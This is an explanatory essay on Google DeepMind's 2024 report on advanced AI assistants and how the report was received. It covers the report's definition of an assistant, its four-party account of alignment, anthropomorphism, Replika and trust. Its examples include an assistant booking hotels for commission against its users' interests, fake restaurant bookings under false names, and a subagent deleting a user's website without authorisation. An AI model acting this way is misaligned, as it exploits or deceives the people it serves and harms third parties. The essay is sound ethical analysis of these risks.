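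*ASTELD* (2026) defines an autonomous AI agent as a system in which a language model plans how to achieve the user's goals, uses external tools, acts without approval at every step and keeps a persistent state, which retains information from one interaction to the next. Chapter 2's definition does not require a persistent state, so a booking assistant that forgot everything after each meal would still meet it. However, an agent could hardly complete a week's work if it forgot everything overnight.

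Nothing in Chapter 2 limits how long an assistant may work, so an agent that runs for days can meet the definition. But it is harder for such an agent to act in line with the user's expectations, because at the start the user can't assign probabilities to strategies that will only become available on the third day. The chance of departing from those expectations also grows with the number of steps. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of staying within what the user expects, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In practice the steps are not independent. *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that an early error or malicious instruction can influence later decisions. The chapter recommends checking in at key decision points during tasks with several stages, which matters more the longer an assistant works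 alone.

Teams of agents fit the definition less neatly, because it describes a single agent that talks to a user. Suppose a user asks for a website, and the agent that receives the request divides the work among five others that never talk to the user. It makes more sense to treat the whole team as one assistant than to treat the five as the first agent's tools, because they plan and act for themselves, which the chapter says tools do not. The user has expectations about how the team will make the website, whichever agent does the work. If one of the five deletes the user's old site to save space, the assistant has malfunctioned, even if the first agent had no information about the deletion.

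## How the definition was used and how the report was received

Chapter 2 leaves open what makes an assistant good. Other authors in the report address that question, and they rely on the definition to very different degrees. The alignment chapter builds directly on it. The chapters on human-like design and relationships use a phrase or two from it, but much of their evidence comes from chatbots that may not be assistants as Chapter 2 defines them.

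### Alignment with four parties

In Chapter 5, Gabriel and Keeling set three conditions for an assistant to be aligned with its user. It must benefit the user, the user must have asked for the benefit, and the benefit must come "in the way they expect to be benefitted". They refer readers to Chapter 2 here, and the condition about expectations closely follows the end of that chapter's definition, but the requirement to benefit the user is new. The travel assistant that books hotels for commission can meet its users' expectations and still fail this requirement, if they would have done better booking for themselves. It is then misaligned under Chapter 5 but still an assistant under Chapter 2, because the definition is meant to be non-moralised.

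The formula may not have come from Chapter 2. Manzini and colleagues repeat it almost word for word in Chapter 11, but cite Chapter 4 and a 2023 work by Joel Lehman, another of the report's 57 authors.

Gabriel and Keeling make their other substantial use of Chapter 2 when they discuss Askell and colleagues' popular 2021 standard that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Under that standard, an assistant should serve the interests of a group of people. Gabriel and Keeling object that helping one person can harm another, and that weighing the benefit against the harm may be the wrong response when someone's rights, such as a right to privacy, are involved. Citing Chapter 2, they add that the concept of an assistant presumably allows some partiality towards its user. This seems right, since a system that gave the last free table to whichever stranger wanted it most would hardly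 be acting on its user's behalf.

Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", so they describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. There are twelve ways for one party to gain at another's expense, and Gabriel and Keeling count six of them as misalignment. These are when the assistant, the developer or society gains unduly at the user's expense, and when the assistant, the user or the developer gains unduly at society's. A loss to the developer doesn't count, so a product whose strong privacy protections please users but deprive a company of valuable data is still aligned, though it may be commercially unviable. Gabriel and Keeling add two failures from which nobody gains, in which a system harms its user or society, for example by breaking down.

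Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and a co-author of Chapter 11, gave a good test case in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. A user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table, then makes 50 more bookings under false names so that the room will be empty. This would surprise most users, so an assistant that followed Chapter 2 would check with the user first. But suppose the user says yes, and comes to expect the same every year. The assistant is then pursuing the user's goal in the way the user expects, and nothing in Chapter 2 counts against it. Chapter 5 explains that the bookings are wrong because they harm the restaurant and the other diners.

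The word "disproportionately", which Gabriel and Keeling use to separate misalignment from ordinary advantage, is hard to apply because even an assistant that books the last table at a restaurant favours its user over someone else. Gabriel and Keeling think intuition is often enough to tell when an assistant has gone too far, but that harder cases call for principles reached through fair public deliberation. They also acknowledge that developers currently choose many of these principles in private. Until that changes, developers decide what counts as a proportionate share for the other three parties.

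### Human-like design

In Chapter 10, Akbulut and colleagues describe how an assistant's design can lead to harm. People respond, largely without meaning to, to cues such as a human voice, a "typing" icon or a sentence like "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well", and come to trust the system or grow attached to it. They may then tell it things they would normally tell only a close friend, adopt its opinions, or rely on it in a mental health crisis. Some feel betrayed when it stops behaving like a friend, and others feel guilty about neglecting it.

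A model can learn the cues from its training data without developers adding them deliberately. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis which found that a fifth of the dialogues in common training data contained statements that would seem human-like coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

These harms all depend on one part of Chapter 2's definition, the natural language interface. Planning and acting for the user hardly matter, since a chatbot that couldn't book a table could still cause all of them. Akbulut and colleagues work mostly with their own category, "conversational AI", meaning a language agent that developers have optimised for dialogue.

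The chapter by Akbulut and colleagues also raises a problem with the definition's phrase about expectations. A lonely user might expect an assistant to answer as a loving partner would. If the assistant's job is to avoid surprising the user, it should keep up the act, but Akbulut and colleagues treat the expectation as part of what goes wrong. The summary of Chapter 16, on misinformation, raises a similar concern about politics, that assistants may give people biased information "in attempting to align to user expectations". Chapter 5 also requires a benefit, so the report as a whole is consistent, but a reader who remembers only the one-sentence definition will miss the problem.

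Chapter 10 calls for AI systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most decisions about human-like features to case-by-case judgement. It describes its longer-term scenarios, in which people come to prefer assistants to other people, as hypothetical.

### Relationships and the Replika example

Chapter 11 names four risks in relationships between people and assistants, and pairs each with a value that good human relationships respect:

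- An assistant can harm its user directly, which violates the value of benefit. A New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner, for instance, recommended a drink that would have produced chlorine gas.
- It can stunt the user's growth by always agreeing, which violates the value of flourishing.
- It can exploit emotional dependence, which violates autonomy.
- It can create material dependence without its developer making any commitment to the user's needs, which violates care.

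Manzini and colleagues count a relationship as appropriate if it avoids such faults. They don't describe an ideal relationship, because users may reasonably disagree about what that would be. Keeling, Street and their co-authors gave much the same reason for keeping moral requirements out of the definition.

Much of the chapter's evidence comes from Replika, a companion chatbot made by the company Luka. One user liked having a companion without "baggage, attitude, ego", and added that "a robot has no bad updates". Luka could change every user's companion overnight, and users had no comparable power over the company. When it discontinued some of Replika's features in early 2023, users wrote that they had lost their best friend, or that their partner had "got a lobotomy".

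In the chapter's example of material dependence, a visually impaired person decides not to join a scheme that helps people find their way around cities, because an AI assistant already does this. If the developer withdraws the assistant, the person has neither. Manzini and colleagues argue that developers who let people become this dependent take on some of the moral duties that therapists and doctors have, and should at least protect users from harm when a service closes.

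It is doubtful whether Replika was an assistant in Chapter 2's sense. Its purpose in 2023 was to keep people company, which hardly counts as planning and carrying out sequences of actions on their behalf. The example is still relevant, because if conversation alone can produce this much attachment, giving the system access to someone's calendar and bank account is unlikely to produce less. But it is evidence only about the effects of conversation. When Chapter 11 discusses action, it uses Chapter 2's account of agency to argue that the more an assistant does by itself, the less control its user may have. Its example is AutoGPT, an experimental program that could work through a task without continuous human input, and the chapter doesn't describe anyone harmed by it.

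Gabriel told Hendrix that 90% of Replika users in one recent study regarded their companions as essentially human-like, and that preliminary evidence didn't show this to be necessarily harmful. Gabriel worried more that users place a great deal of trust in the company behind the companion.

### Trust in the assistant and its developer

Chapter 12, by Manzini, Keeling, Nahema Marchal and Gabriel, separates trust in competence from trust in alignment, and trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. A user of a travel assistant might therefore ask four questions, namely whether the assistant is competent, whether it is aligned, whether its developer is competent, and whether its developer is aligned.

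| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Will it enter the right date? | Will it choose the hotel that suits me? |
| The developer | Can the company keep my card details safe? | Will the company put my interests before its commission? |

A user can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, a user may be able to trust the commission-seeking assistant completely with dates but not at all with the choice of hotel. The Replika users complained largely about the developer. Manzini and colleagues therefore recommend measures at three levels: the design of assistants, the practices of the companies that make them, and oversight by third parties.

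The functional definition supplies the standard for judging an assistant's competence. An assistant that checks with its user before booking also gives them evidence about what it will do, and according to Chapter 12, people need less trust the more evidence they have.

The chapter also cites a 2020 review of experiments, in which Glikson and Woolley found that people's trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, while their trust in AI without a physical body tends to start high and fall, possibly because they expect too much at first. New users of an assistant are therefore likely to have the least accurate expectations, and the assistant has to start from them. This creates a difficulty for Chapter 2, which allows for expectations to improve as users learn what the system can do but doesn't cover how an assistant should treat mistaken expectations.

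Some of the report's contributors developed their chapters into peer-reviewed conference papers in 2024: "All Too Human?" on anthropomorphism, "The Code That Binds Us" on relationships, and "Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?" on trust. Street is not an author of any of the three. Chapter 2, which contains the definition, does not appear to have led to a separate paper, so anyone citing the definition has to cite the whole report.

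### Early reactions

Google DeepMind shared the report with Axios before anyone else, and Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024) quoted the definition in full. The article then explained that working on someone's behalf requires representing their values and interests and following society's norms. The report does ask this of a *good* assistant, but the article did not distinguish it from the definition in Chapter 2, under which a system that neglects its user's interests can still be an assistant.

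Other coverage concentrated on particular risks. The Decoder emphasized anthropomorphism with the headline *Google DeepMind researchers call for limits on AI that mimics humans*. The headline is accurate for systems that hide that they are AI, but it is stronger than Chapter 10's view of human-like features in general.

Andrew Maynard, who writes the newsletter *The Future of Being Human*, praised the report's breadth and care more than any one argument. In *Are we ready to navigate the complex ethics of advanced AI assistants?*, he called it "one of the most comprehensive and thoughtful papers" on responsible AI development in some time, and essential reading for anyone who builds or deploys assistants. Wegner (2024)iposted a link to the report on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the title *Paper*, and remarked that a few of its authors came from that community.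 Nobody commented. The report's length of more than 200 pages may have discouraged discussion, though one thread is weak evidence of that.

The fullest public discussion was Vallor and Gabriel's July 2024 interview with Hendrix, the editor of the non-profit site Tech Policy Press. Hendrix began by asking what an advanced AI assistant is, and Gabriel described an agent that helps its user with a wide range of tasks and can take a long sequence of actions without the user's direct involvement. Although he was speaking in conversation, it is notable that Gabriel, who co-wrote the definition, emphasised autonomy and left out the user's expectations. His description also seems to exclude specialist assistants, which Chapter 2 includes.

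### What later writers took from the report

The clearest later use is in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which collects frameworks that classify the risks of AI. Its February 2026 entry lists the report as the twenty-fourth framework and includes 20 risk categories from it. Eight of these are about relations between people and assistants, including emotional dependence, material dependence and "frictionless relationships".

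The entry also gives the definition, with a slight change from agents "whose function is to plan and execute" actions in line with the user's expectations to agents "that plan and execute" them. Whoever wrote it probably wanted a shorter sentence, but the missing words defined an assistant by its function. Under MIT's wording, a malfunctioning assistant no longer counts as an assistant, which is awkward in a list of things that go wrong with assistants.

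Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society loosened the definition further in *Beyond Intelligence*. Introducing an event it held with Google DeepMind, the centre described assistants as a subset of AI agents "more closely tethered to their users". This keeps the central idea that an assistant belongs to someone but drops most of the rest of the definition.

The paper *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which studies AI companions that can act on their own, cites the report. Such companions combine the emotional attachment that people felt to Replika with the agency that Chapter 2 describes, so they match Chapter 11's concerns better than Replika did. As described earlier, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the definition with one that mentions no user. In these few cases, the risk categories have lasted better than the definition, understandably, since a researcher can use a category such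 as "material dependence" without first deciding what an assistant is.

### Google's use of the report and the question of who decides

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, defined agents at the company's annual conference on 14 May 2024, less than four weeks after the report came out. Hendrix quotes him describing them as systems that reason, plan and remember in order to get something done "on your behalf and most importantly, under your supervision". The first part resembles Chapter 2's definition, but supervision requires the user to keep watch, whereas Chapter 2's safeguard, the user's expectations, requires the assistant to anticipate what would surprise the user. Chapter 2's requirement is more practical for an agent that works through the night.

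In March 2025 the team behind Google Workspace, Google's office software, published an interview with Gabriel about the report. When asked which assistants the report covered, Gabriel answered with examples, from tools that manage a calendar to a research helper that has read every scientific paper.

There is some evidence that Gabriel's research has affected Google's models. Baird (2026) profiled Gabriel in the Guardian article *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*. According to TNW's summary of the profile, *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of Gabriel's work. This matches Chapter 10's advice, but Gabriel had been at DeepMind since 2017 and had warned about human-like language models before the report, so the report may not be the reason for the training.

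The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) went further in *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), reporting that DeepMind already uses the four-party account of alignment internally. The claim is plausible, since a list of eight failures is easy to turn into a checklist, but the evidence for it is weak. The article appeared about three weeks after the Guardian profile and covers much of the same material, so it is probably not an independent source, and it gives no example of a decision that the account changed.

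Critics of corporate AI ethics often accuse companies of "ethics washing", or funding ethical research to look responsible while carrying on as before. None of the responses described here makes this charge against the report, although Hendrix came near it by asking whether the present industry, or even the present form of capitalism, is fit to deploy such technology. Gabriel replied that developers of a technology know things about it before others do, and so have a responsibility to think ahead. Vallor, who does not work for Google, said more bluntly that commercial incentives in AI are misaligned with the outcomes people want. Vallor also objected to talk of what "we" should build, because a few governments and large companies have most of the power to choose.

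Vallor proposed sharing that power instead of giving people "a voice, but not a say". Her proposal addresses a deeper problem than the one the report admits, which is that specialists wrote most of it. Participatory research would have let more people comment on the risks of assistants, but not stop a product. Chapter 5 supports her view, since it bases legitimate principles on fair public deliberation. By that standard, Google's researchers can propose a way of thinking about everyone's claims, but they can't settle how much each claim should count. A co-author's public criticism is a point in the project's favour, though it shows more about the freedom of an outside academic than about Google's conduct.

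Helen King, another of the 57 authors, sets DeepMind's strategy on responsible AI. TNW reports that she compared the job to making a knife, whose maker can't control how people use it but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison suits the risk of malicious use, but it suits assistants in general less well. A knife does nothing on its owner's behalf, and its maker can't change it after selling it, whereas Luka changed Replika when people were already using it.
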